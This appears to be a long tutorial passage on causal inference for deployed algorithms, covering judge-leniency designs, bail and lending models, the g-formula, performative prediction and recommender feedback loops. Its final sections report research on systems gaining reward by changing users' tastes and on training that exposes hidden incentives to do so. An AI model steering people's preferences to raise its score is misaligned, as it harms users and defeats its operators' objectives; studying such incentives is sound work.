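This is the failure rate among defendants the judges disagree about. It is well above the 20% rate among everyone the lenient judge released, and the lower rate would be a poor guide to releasing more people.

*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) sets out what such a calculation requires. Assignment must be as good as random, at least among cases that could have gone to the same people. If one judge's defendants have longer criminal records than another's in the same court, assignment probably was not as good as random. The judge must also affect the outcome only through the decision being studied. A patent examiner who gives firms useful advice as well as granting patents would violate the second requirement.

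The most demanding condition is *monotonicity*, which here means that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would release. With many judges, it means that they all rank defendants in the same order and differ only in their cutoff for release. Differences in skill make this doubtful. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite research that attributes about 40% of the variation in leniency among radiologists to skill.

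The data sometimes show a violation, such as different average outcomes for two equally lenient judges, or an impossible result. If 30 of the lenient judge's defendants had missed their court dates, the calculation would give a failure rate of 105%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues warn that their own test will probably catch only gross violations. They also show that a weaker condition is enough for a meaningful average effect. The judges who would release a given defendant need only be more lenient, on average, than those who would not. Evidence from courts where several judges hear the same case suggests that judges' rankings often differ, but not enough to cause a large bias.

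When there are many judges with few cases each, measuring leniency from all of a judge's cases brings back some of the original confounding. Releasing a defendant raises that judge's measured leniency, so the measure partly reflects the case under study. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend an estimator that leaves out each case when measuring the judge's leniency for that case. They applied it to a study of patents and start-ups and confirmed that winning a patent leads firms to seek and win more patents later, although the size and precision of the estimates changed.

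Even a sound leniency design leaves out defendants whom every judge would release or every judge would jail. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) examines the assumptions needed to use such data to calculate a model's exact error rate for everyone, and describes them as overly strong.

### The bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, is the best-known paper to use judges' leniency to evaluate an algorithm. They trained a model on New York City cases to predict what defendants would do if released, then compared its choices with the judges'.

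The lenient judge above released 80 defendants, all of whom have recorded outcomes, so we can test the algorithm on them without guessing what a jailed defendant would have done. Suppose the algorithm jails the 20 it rates most risky. If six of the remaining 60 missed their court dates, while nine of the 60 the strict judge released did, the algorithm was better than the strict judge at choosing which extra people to jail.

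In a broader policy simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. In the main analysis, "crime" means failing to appear in court.

The simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues depends on more than random assignment. Cutting jailing by 41.9% means releasing some people whom judges jailed, and there is no data on what those people would have done if released. Rambachan and colleagues object that studies of this kind give a single estimate when the data allow a range. Kleinberg and colleagues did try different assumptions about how often jailed defendants would have failed to appear, which makes their result more credible, but it still depends on those assumptions.

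The comparison based on leniency tests a lenient judge and an algorithm working together. The judge had already jailed 20 people, perhaps because of something that happened in the courtroom, and the algorithm then chose among the rest. An algorithm deciding alone might do worse.

Judges may also care about things the model does not predict, such as violence or racial inequality. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This answers the objection for the goals they measured. A more cautious claim is that some judges misjudge risk, whether or not an algorithm would do better. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's later estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic prediction mistakes.

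A simulation also cannot show how judges would respond to the advice. After New Jersey introduced algorithmic assessments in 2017, pretrial detention fell by 67%. But Liu and colleagues caution that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of wider reforms, and that officials who disagree with a tool's goals may ignore it.

### Thresholds and staggered roll-outs

Some rules create comparable groups by accident. If an agency gives support to everyone with a risk score of 600 or more, people who score 599 and 601 should be nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes at 600 estimates the effect of support. This fails if caseworkers raise favoured clients' scores to reach 600, and an unusual number of scores at or just above 600 would suggest that they do. The estimate applies only near the threshold. The method also needs outcomes for people on both sides, so a lender could use it to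 study later bankruptcy but not repayment, because rejected applicants have no loan to repay.

If, during a staggered roll-out of home visits, readmissions fall by five points in towns that start the visits and by two points in towns still waiting, the visits appear to have reduced readmissions by three points. This assumes that both groups of towns would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if their trends differed before the visits began. Retraining a shared model during the roll-out would also spoil the comparison, as it does in an A/B test.

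### When earlier decisions change later confounders

An earlier decision can change a later confounder, as when a high interest rate leaves a customer short of cash. In HIV care, treatment affects a patient's CD4 immune cell count, which predicts survival and guides later treatment. *gfoRmula* (2019) notes that standard adjustment generally fails in this situation.

*Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* uses a hypothetical cohort of 15,000 people to show how large the error can be. We can apply its numbers to a bank that charges each customer a high or low interest rate in each of two years. After the first year, the bank records who is short of cash. The last two columns show how many customers then missed a payment.

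| First-year rate | Short of cash | High rate in second year | Low rate in second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 567/630 (90%) | 4,536/5,670 (80%) |
| High | No | 1,008/3,360 (30%) | 294/840 (35%) |
| Low | Yes | 108/180 (60%) | 576/720 (80%) |
| Low | No | 900/1,800 (50%) | 720/1,800 (40%) |

Suppose the bank set the first rate at random and based the second only on the first rate and the customer's cash. It wants to know how outcomes would differ if it charged everyone the low rate in both years rather than the high rate in both.

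The raw records make low rates look harmful. Among customers who paid the low rate twice, 51% missed a payment, compared with 39% of those who paid the high rate twice. This comparison is confounded because the bank gave the low rate in the second year mostly to people who were short of cash.

Ordinary adjustment gives both groups the same mixture of customers. In the whole cohort, 48% were short of cash, so the estimates are

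Low rate twice: (0.8 × 0.48) + (0.4 × 0.52) ≈ 0.59

High rate twice: (0.9 × 0.48) + (0.3 × 0.52) ≈ 0.59

The rates now seem to make no difference, but the adjustment has removed one of the main ways a low rate helps. It treats 48% of both groups as short of cash, when the actual share was 60% after a high first-year rate and only 20% after a low one.

The *g-formula*, which the statistician James Robins published in 1986, keeps this effect by using the mixture that each first decision would produce. With a₁ and a₂ for the two rates and l for the cash position, it is

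P(y | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ_l P(y | a₁, l, a₂) P(l | a₁)

The only difference from ordinary adjustment is that the weight is P(l | a₁) instead of P(l). The estimates become

Low rate twice: (0.8 × 0.2) + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.48

High rate twice: (0.9 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.66

Charging the low rate in both years would therefore reduce missed payments by 18 percentage points. The estimated effect from the same records was a 12-point increase before adjustment and zero after it.

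Adjusting for a consequence of treatment can also mislead. *A Tutorial on Doubly Robust Learning for Causal Inference* (2024) warns that it can create a false link between the treatment and unmeasured causes of the outcome. Among customers who are short of cash, one with a low rate may have lost a job, while one with a high rate may be short only because of the rate. Comparing the two would make the high rate look safer than it is.

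With more decisions, the g-formula averages again at each step over the confounders that would follow from everything before. The bank has to record the confounders at every step, and it needs overlap for whole sequences of decisions. If each of 12 monthly decisions has an 80% chance of matching a proposed policy, only about 7% of customers will match it all year, and the estimate for the rest will depend heavily on the fitted models. Analysts can check those models by simulating the old policy and comparing the results with the records, although a match doesn't rule out a missing confounder. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* also describes a version of inverse propensity weighting that handles this kind of feedback. It needs a model of each past decision instead of how the confounders develop.

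### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

In a *sensitivity analysis*, the analyst works out how badly the assumption of no unmeasured confounding would have to fail before the decision changed.

Suppose loan officers approved half the applicants with a certain profile, and 8% of those defaulted. The lender loses money on a group if more than 12% default. Let Γ be the default rate of the refused applicants divided by that of the approved ones. If a new automated rule approved everyone with this profile, the default rate would be

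(0.5 × 8%) + (0.5 × Γ × 8%) = 4% + 4% × Γ

This reaches 12% when Γ is 2, so approving everyone is better than approving nobody unless the refused applicants are more than twice as likely to default as those the officers approved. But the lender could instead keep its officers. Compared with them, the automated rule adds only the people they refused, whose default rate is Γ × 8%. That rate reaches 12% when Γ is 1.5. The strength of confounding needed to overturn a decision therefore depends on the alternative it is compared with.

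To judge whether 1.5 is plausible, the lender could leave out a feature it recorded, such as income, and see how much its predictions for refused applicants change. If leaving out income produces a ratio of only 1.2, an unrecorded factor would have to matter a good deal more than income to overturn the decision.

Rambachan and colleagues applied this reasoning to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to loans, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. The unfunded applicants included people who had turned down the bank's offer, perhaps for a better one elsewhere. A credit score trained on the funded loans had a mean squared error 24.2% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for those with above-median incomes. This gap could disappear among all applicants only if the analysis allowed unfunded applicants to be at least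 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same features. This does not settle whether the gap is real, but people who know the bank's customers can judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

Allowing for hidden confounding also changed which applicants looked like good risks. If the bank lent only to the third of applicants with the lowest predicted risk, allowing for a ratio of up to 2 would reverse the decision on 10.1% of applications.

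### Worst-case policies and abstaining

A lender can account for this uncertainty by choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Rambachan and colleagues prove that decision rules based on their estimated bounds approach this standard as the data grow. If refusing an applicant costs the lender nothing, it approves an applicant only when the highest plausible default rate is below 12%.

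With such caution, the lender never observes the missing outcomes, so the uncertainty never shrinks. The rule also counts only the lender's losses and leaves out what a reliable applicant loses by being refused.

One alternative is to keep the existing policy by default and change a decision only if the change would be an improvement under every plausible value of Γ. Suppose the lender considers values from 1 to 2. For the profile above, the refused applicants' default rate could be from 8% to 16%, so the automated rule might do better or worse than the officers. For another profile, officers approved 90% of applicants, and 3% of those defaulted. The refused applicants' default rate would be at most 6%, so the lender can safely approve them all.

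For the first profile, the model should *abstain*, making no recommendation and leaving the decision to the officers. Abstaining is right when the plausible range includes values that favour each option and no proxy or leniency design can narrow it. It is particularly useful here because the confounding arose from information that officers had but that was missing from the database, and the officers continue to use that information. Their decisions may still be unfair or wrong, and the people they refuse still go without a loan.

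These methods are still developing, and Kern and colleagues list policies that are robust to confounding as one direction for future research. Some improvements can be established without assuming a limit on Γ. In the second profile, at least 87.3% of all applicants would repay even if every refused applicant would default, so a rule that predicted default for the whole group would be wrong about most of them. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, develop this idea for comparisons between two groups. When the data show that an existing yes-or-no algorithm is inefficient, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and does not widen the gap between their approval rates, whatever the missing outcomes are. Their software and empirical applications were still in preparation in October 2026.

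When the range remains too wide, the lender can collect some of the missing outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) studies which ones to collect when estimating *tail risk*, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. It ranks each kind of missing outcome by how much uncertainty collecting it would remove per unit of cost. A lender could use such a ranking to decide which of the applicants it would normally refuse should get a small trial loan.

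## Retraining on data the model has influenced

Most operators retrain their models regularly because accuracy tends to fall as the world changes. If the model causes part of that change, each retraining leads to another. A bank that fits its loan-default model to last year's records will charge different interest rates this year, and those rates will change the records used to fit next year's model.

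Perdomo and colleagues ask where this process ends up. Their *distribution map* D takes each setting θ of a model's parameters to D(θ), the distribution of data that would follow from do(deploy θ). The bank usually doesn't know this map and sees only the data produced by the model in use. The basic theory assumes that a model always produces the same distribution of data, whichever models came before it. This is a simplification, because last year's interest rate can still affect a customer's finances this year. Later researchers have extended the theory to data that depend on the past.

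The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data it would itself induce:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears in both the loss and the distribution, a model can score well by fitting the data closely or by making the data easier to fit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these *learning* and *steering*.

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all models when each is scored on the data it induces. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that the first model induces, so retraining returns the same model. An operator can check stability by retraining on current data and seeing whether the model changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that optimality is much harder to certify because it depends on how every other model would do on data that nobody has collected.

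### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which we can turn into a bank with two equally large groups of customers, X = 1 and X = −1. The bank predicts a default risk of 1/2 + θX, and the true risk is

P(default | X) = 1/2 + μX + εθX

Here μ is the difference that exists without the model, and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. If the bank predicts 50% for everyone (θ = 0), 70% of the first group and 30% of the second will default. Retraining to minimize squared error matches the predictions to the latest default rates, so each retraining changes θ to 0.2 + 0.25θ.

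| θ | Prediction for first group | Default rate that follows | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 76.3% | 0.181 |
| 0.2625 | 76.3% | 76.6% | 0.179 |
| 0.267 (stable) | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| 0.4 (optimal) | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

Retraining tends towards μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.267, where predictions match outcomes. At the performative optimum, μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4, the bank predicts that 90% will default and only 80% do. The optimal model still has the lower loss. If a group's default rate is p and the prediction is f, the average squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². The first term measures how unpredictable individual customers are, and it shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. The total is 0.179 + 0 at the stable point and 0.16 + 0.01 at the optimum. By exaggerating the risk, the optimal model makes defaults more predictable, which lowers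 the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

All of this gain comes from steering. On the data that the stable model induces, the optimal model would have a loss of 0.197, which is worse than the stable model's 0.179. Ordinary retraining would also move the bank away from the optimum. On the optimal model's own data, a model with θ = 0.3 has a loss of 0.16, compared with the optimal model's 0.17, so it looks like an improvement. Once the bank deploys it, the default rates change and its loss rises to 0.175. Further retraining leads back to θ = 0.267, and each step looks like an improvement when tested on existing data.

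Neither definition depends on whether customers are better off. The optimal model has raised the first group's default rate from 70% to 80% and lowered the second group's from 30% to 20%, so half of all customers default, as they would have without it. Its loss would be the same if the outcome were repayment instead of default. The stable model also makes the first group default more often than it otherwise would, and because its predictions are accurate, the bank would have no reason to look for the cause. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data never provide evidence against the model, even when a better one exists.

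How far an operator can steer people depends partly on its position in the market. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure this ability with *performative power*, the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause with a given set of actions. A firm with no performative power can learn from people's data but can't change it. In a simple model of competition, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms that offer interchangeable services have none.

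### When repeated retraining converges

In the coin example, each retraining cuts the distance to the stable point to a quarter. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which depends on three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. The distance between two datasets is the smallest average distance that their points would have to travel to turn one into the other.
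- The *smoothness* β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point or a parameter moves by one unit.
- The *strong convexity* γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards, so a larger γ means a more sharply defined best model.

If the deployed parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most ε, the slope of the average loss changes by at most εβ, and the best model for the new data moves by at most εβ/γ. When this number is below 1, each correction is smaller than the last. Repeated retraining then converges to a single stable point, and after k rounds

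‖θ_k − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^k ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖

The condition is therefore ε < γ/β. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds are enough to reduce the distance about a thousandfold. If it is 0.95, the same reduction is guaranteed only after about 135 rounds, or 135 years for a bank that retrains once a year.

A separate theorem shows that if the loss is strongly convex and changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit, every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every performative optimum. When a model has little influence, retraining therefore leads to a model that is close to optimal as well as stable. Engineers can raise γ by adding a penalty for large parameters, which helps retraining converge but makes the model fit the data less closely.

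If any one of the convergence theorem's conditions fails, retraining can fail to converge. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a loss that is linear in θ, and therefore not strongly convex, so the best model is always at one end of the permitted range, −1 or 1. The model's influence on the data then makes retraining alternate between these two values forever, however weak that influence is. Strong convexity mainly speeds up training in ordinary supervised learning, but here it determines whether retraining converges.

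They also simulated the process using real financial records from a public credit-scoring dataset of 18,357 people. They wrote a rule for how applicants would alter three of their ten recorded features, such as how many credit lines they had open, to lower their predicted risk. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted strongly. Only the weakest reaction they tried met the convergence theorem's condition, so retraining on a particular problem may converge even when feedback is stronger than the theorem allows.

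### Thresholds and mixtures of models

Economists considered a similar problem in the 1950s, when they asked whether a public forecast could still come true if people reacted to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount the answer from Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon. If the outcome is a continuous function of the forecast, and both lie between 0 and 1, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes. The graph of the outcome against the forecast is an unbroken curve from the left side of the unit square to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

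Decisions based on a threshold break this continuity. Suppose a hospital phones patients after discharge if their predicted risk of returning is at least 60%. In one group of similar patients, 90% return without the calls and 50% return with them. If the hospital predicts 90%, it makes the calls and 50% return. If it retrains on that year's data, it predicts 50%, makes no calls, and 90% return. The predictions alternate forever because no forecast for this group is right once the hospital acts on it.

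Minimizing performative risk can also lead to bad decisions for this group. If predictions are whole percentages, the best prediction that leads to calls is 60%, with a squared error of 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. The best one that doesn't is 59%, with an error of 0.09 + 0.096 = 0.186. The performatively optimal model therefore predicts 59%, and the hospital doesn't make calls that would have kept 40 in every 100 of these patients from coming back. Calls raise the loss because they make these patients' outcomes harder to predict.

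A mixture of models can be stable even when no single model is. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove this for a broad class of learning methods in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. A method's *regret* is the total loss of the models it deployed minus the total loss of the best single model for the same data, chosen in hindsight. A method is *no-regret* if its average regret tends to zero. If such a method produces T models and the operator picks one at random for each deployment, no fixed model can beat this mixture on the mixture's own data by more than Regret(T)/T on average. The proof needs no assumption about how people react, so it covers thresholds. For squared error, this bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T.

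The hospital can stop its predictions from swinging between extremes by retraining on all past years instead of only the latest one. Suppose it makes no calls in the first year. Its predictions for the following years are then 90%, 70%, 63%, 60%, 58% and 63%, and they gradually approach 60%. In the long run, the hospital makes the calls in about three years out of four, and the average return rate is 60%. The predictions are therefore right on average, although the actual rate in any given year is either 50% or 90%. A patient's care still depends on the year of discharge, even after the predictions settle.

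Farina and Perdomo also explain why mixtures are useful when the data change smoothly. If εβ/γ is above 1, finding a single stable model can be *PPAD-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Mixtures avoid this difficulty. The result is a theorem about stability, so it does not guarantee low performative risk or good outcomes, and they did not test it on a deployed system.

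### Learning how people respond

To do better than a stable model, an operator needs to know how people would respond to models it has not deployed. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues propose learning this from past records, in a method they call *predicting from predictions*. They assume that a prediction affects a person's outcome but not who applies or what features they have. The operator trains a second model to predict the outcome from both the features and the prediction that the old model made at the time. If the causal effect is identifiable, this second model estimates

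E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

The operator can then set ŷ to a new model's predictions and forecast the outcomes before deploying that model. If each additional point of predicted risk adds half a point of real risk, and the new model's predictions are 20 points higher than the old one's, a model that ignores past predictions will underestimate the risk by 10 points.

In general, the effect is not identifiable from a deterministic model's records, because they lack overlap. Randomising the predictions solves this as long as the old model could have made any prediction the new one would make for the same person. If the noise is bounded, the records support conclusions only about models whose predictions are similar to the old one's. Unbounded noise identifies the effect for any new model, given enough data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that lenders face regulatory obstacles to assigning interest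 rates at random.

They also describe two ways to identify the effect without randomising. The first relies on machine learning models often being more complicated than the relationships they predict. Suppose default risk is a linear function of debt x plus an unknown multiple b of the bank's prediction, which was 0.4x² + 0.2x. If the recorded risk contains the term 0.2x², that term can only have come through the prediction, so b = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The second applies the threshold method to predictions that come in grades, such as low and high risk, and attributes a sudden jump in defaults at the boundary between grades to the grade itself.

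Both methods rely on knowledge from outside the data. If debt itself had a curved effect on default, the first calculation would attribute the curve to the wrong cause. To apply either result to everyone, the operator must also assume that the effects of features and predictions are additive. Otherwise, the jump between grades measures the effect only for people near the boundary.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method on American census data with simulated effects of predictions on outcomes. When the effect was not identifiable, including the old predictions made forecasts of outcomes under a new model less accurate than leaving them out. When any one of the three conditions held, the method did about as well as a model trained on data from the new deployment. An operator who adds old predictions to the training data without checking these conditions could therefore get less accurate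 forecasts.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an evaluation that also applied this approach to a deployed system, which warns schools across Wisconsin about pupils who may drop out. If the warnings work, a prediction that a pupil will drop out should make dropping out less likely. Farina and Perdomo cite the evaluation as evidence of a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff where pupils start to receive help. The early convergence theorems ruled out this kind of discontinuity.

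An operator can also search for the performative optimum by deploying slightly different models and comparing their losses. In the coin example, the performative risk is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.5θ². A bank that tried θ = 0.25 and θ = 0.30 would measure losses of 0.181 and 0.175, raise θ further, and eventually reach the optimum at 0.4. This works because the curve has only one low point. In general, performative risk can have several low points even when the loss has only one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report conditions, found by Miller and colleagues (2021), under which this cannot happen. These conditions hold, for example, for some problems in which the data shift in proportion to the model's parameters.

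When the curve is less regular, the operator has to explore more widely but doesn't have to try every model. Each deployment produces a whole dataset on which the operator can score any other model. If the operator also knows a limit on how strongly people react, it can rule out some models without deploying them.

Minimising performative risk still leads to models like the one that predicts 59% and makes no calls. Kim and Perdomo (2023) study a more flexible approach, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise. An operator randomises predictions to learn a model of how outcomes respond to them, then uses this model to choose the best predictor for any objective in a chosen family. The objective can be better outcomes instead of accuracy. Kim and Perdomo prove that a fairly simple model can be enough, even if people's true responses are complicated, provided that the objectives and the candidate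 predictors are simple. A hospital that used this approach to minimise the number of patients who return would make the calls, because it would be choosing a policy by its value.

### Drawing conclusions from a sample that has reacted

Operators often try a model on some people before using it on everyone. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask how well such a model generalizes when both the people in the trial and the wider population react to it. Their main example is an employment agency that predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time and offers those people training. The agency tests the model in a few job centres, retrains it on the results, and then considers using it throughout Germany.

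The proven upper limits on the model's error grow with m/n, the share of people in the sample whose data changed in response to the predictions. So the more people the agency helps during the trial, the less certain it can be that the model will work on people outside it. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as predicted while everyone else does the opposite, so the model looks excellent in the trial but fails when the agency uses it more widely.

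Their advice differs from that of Perdomo and colleagues, who allow the operator to collect fresh data from the whole population after each deployment. Here, the agency retrains on the same initial sample, which moves further from the original population with each round. When the agency doesn't know how people respond, the first model has the best guarantee. Later rounds still help estimate the share of people who react, and a better estimate tightens the guarantee.

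Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the limits with German labour market records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). With 95% confidence, the retrained model's loss on the original population would exceed its loss on the altered sample by no more than 0.3. The allowance for people's reactions accounted for 0.29 of this, and the limited sample size for only 0.01. The guarantee is loose, since a model that gives everybody a 50% chance has a loss of about 0.69 on the same scale. The records contain no history of predictions, so the study treats the changes as if a model had caused them. In a second exercise with 41,585 people, the researchers simulated the assignments and assumed that training always led to a job.

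Operators may also want to know how far a model's parameters after t rounds of retraining, θ̂_t, are from the parameters they would get with data on the whole population, θ_t. Rodemann and colleagues cite a central limit theorem by Li and colleagues (2025) for this problem. If each round uses a new sample of n people and n is large, the difference θ̂_t − θ_t is approximately normal with a spread proportional to 1/√n, so operators can calculate confidence intervals for it.

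These intervals must allow for errors carried over from earlier rounds. In the coin example, a quarter of the error in one model passes into the next through the data. If each round also adds an independent error with standard deviation σ, the long-run standard deviation of the model's error is σ/√(1 − 0.25²), which is only 3% larger than σ. In a similar system where 90% of each error carried over, the long-run standard deviation would be about 2.3σ, and an analyst who treated the latest sample as ordinary data would be far too confident. The theorem assumes that responses have no memory, and Rodemann and colleagues list small samples and systems with memory as open problems.

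### Reweighting a recommender's own history

A recommender has an advantage over many other systems because its operator knows how it chose what to show. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) use this knowledge to correct the training data in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*. In their example, two users both like dramas, but one also likes horror and the other science fiction. If the system happens to recommend dramas to both at first, both rate them highly, so it recommends more dramas and may never collect the ratings that would show how their tastes differ.

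In their causal graph, the recommendations A_t affect the ratings R_t, and both affect the system's estimate of users' preferences, Θ̂_t. That estimate determines the next recommendations, A_{t+1}. Users' true preferences affect the ratings in every round, but past ratings influence new recommendations only through the system's estimate. It is therefore enough to adjust for this estimate, which the operator has on file:

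P(R_t | do(A_t = a)) = Σ P(R_t | A_t = a, Θ̂_{t−1}) P(Θ̂_{t−1})

The sum runs over the possible estimates. This is the adjustment formula from the kidney-stone example, with the system's estimate in place of stone size. In practice, the operator weights each rating by the inverse probability of the recommendation that produced it.

Overlap is a problem here, because many systems never recommend the same item to the same user twice. Once a user has seen a film, the probability of recommending it again is zero, and the ordinary weight is undefined. Krauth and colleagues assume that a user would rate the film the same way at any time, so that one rating can stand in for the later rounds. Suppose there are N pairs of a user and an item, and the system recommends one pair per round. After t rounds, the rating from round s, whose recommendation had probability p, gets a weight proportional to

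w = [ (t − s) + (N − t) / ((N − s + 1)p) ] / (N − s)

If the system chose at random among the remaining pairs, p would be 1/(N − s + 1) and every weight would be 1. With 100 pairs and 20 rounds, a rating from round 10 gets a weight of about 0.29 if the system was five times as likely to make that recommendation as a random choice would have been, and about 4.6 if it was one fifth as likely. The adjusted data thus resemble ratings of randomly chosen items, without the operator having to show people random items all the time.

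Krauth and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, one that Chaney and colleagues had used to show that recommenders make users more alike and one based on real film ratings. In both, the method improved predictions and rankings compared with ordinary retraining, although a model trained on randomly chosen items usually did better. In another simulation, with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the mean squared error was 2.00 without a correction, 1.90 with the best earlier correction and 1.82 with the new method. They did not test the method on a live recommender.

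The results on similarity were less consistent. In the world based on film ratings, feedback made users' recommendations more alike, and the adjustment reduced the effect. In the world based on Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the ordinary recommender produced less similarity than one trained on random data, and the adjustment increased similarity. Chaney and colleagues had measured similarity against an ideal recommender given users' actual tastes. Krauth and colleagues also compared each system with the same kind of model trained on random data, which separates the effect of feedback from that of the model itself. A model that summarises everyone's tastes in a few dimensions can make recommendations too similar even without feedback, so breaking the feedback loop may not reverse growing similarity.

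The adjustment corrects for the system's influence on which ratings it collected, but it assumes that recommendations do not change what a user would think of an item. Krauth and colleagues suggest adding time to the model if preferences drift. But if months of recommended dramas have given someone a taste for dramas, the reweighted data will accurately reflect the new taste without showing that the recommender helped create it.

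## Preventing systems from gaining by changing people

Reweighting can correct for bias in a recommender's data, but it doesn't stop the recommender from changing people's tastes. More accurate estimates of the recommender's effects could make this problem worse, because it can raise its score by making people easier to please or predict.

An invented news feed can show a certain reader either varied posts or angry political ones. The reader clicks on 50% of the varied posts, which suit their present taste. They click on only 40% of the angry posts in the first month, but those posts change their taste, and from the second month they click on 70%, which brings the six-month average to 65%. A system that correctly estimated its long-run effects would choose the angry posts, whereas one that overlooked the change in taste would expect 40% from them and choose the varied posts.

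A randomised trial would confirm the 65%, so the problem is the objective. Under it, a feed that suits the reader scores the same as one that changes the reader to suit the feed. The performatively optimal bank gained in a similar way, by making its customers' defaults more predictable.

### A test on the causal graph

In the news feed's causal graph, posts affect clicks by two routes. One runs directly from posts to clicks, because people click on what they already like. The other runs from posts to the reader's taste and from there to clicks.

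Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, study such cases with a *causal influence diagram*. This is a causal graph that marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities, the quantities the system is supposed to maximise. They ask whether a system could gain by using its decision D to control some other variable X, and call this an *instrumental control incentive*. Write U for the total utility and U_{X_d} for the utility if X took the value that decision d would give it, while everything else followed the system's actual decision. The incentive exists if, for some d and for every optimal policy,

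E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path D → X → U. This means the decision must be able to affect X, and X must be able to affect U. The reader's taste before they joined affects clicks, but no post can change it. Late-night posts may ruin the reader's sleep, but if sleep has no effect on clicks, the system gains nothing by ruining it. The harm to sleep would then be a side effect, which the test does not cover.

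The graph also suggests changing the reward. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. The recommender then can't increase its reward by changing the user's opinions. The separate model must not learn from people whose opinions were changed by earlier posts, or the reward will again include the effect of those changes. Everitt and colleagues suggest training this model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post.

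A path in the graph shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is or whether a particular training method would produce a system that exploits it.

### How a training method exposed a hidden incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) investigates when training produces systems that exploit such an incentive. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. For example, a news site might drive away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, or change the interests of those who stay. Such shifts can also be good, as when a collision alarm makes crashes rarer.

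Developers can try to prevent unwanted shifts by training a system only on its immediate reward. The reward for changing people comes later, so this training should keep the incentive hidden from the system. Krueger and colleagues built small test environments, which they call unit tests, to check whether the training does this.

In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

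| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now and a full point less in the next round. An agent trained only on immediate reward should therefore defect, which is the desired behaviour here. Cooperating represents giving up some reward now to change the environment and benefit later.

With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common way of tuning models, without changing the rewards. This method trains many copies of a model side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate. One reason is that agents can be ranked for replacement on results that their earlier moves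 improved, even though each agent's training counts only the present round.

A second test used supervised learning. A model had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to predict. Models often learned to do this under population-based training, but not under ordinary training.

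Confounding can also cause failure, even without a longer time horizon. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the prisoner's dilemma test in 10 of 30 runs, although it considered only immediate rewards and involved no population. The researchers had chosen starting conditions that made this failure possible. An agent that seldom changes its move mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, or defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. Cooperation therefore looks better for the present round than it is. The confounder is the agent's habit, which influences both its current move and the situation it faces.

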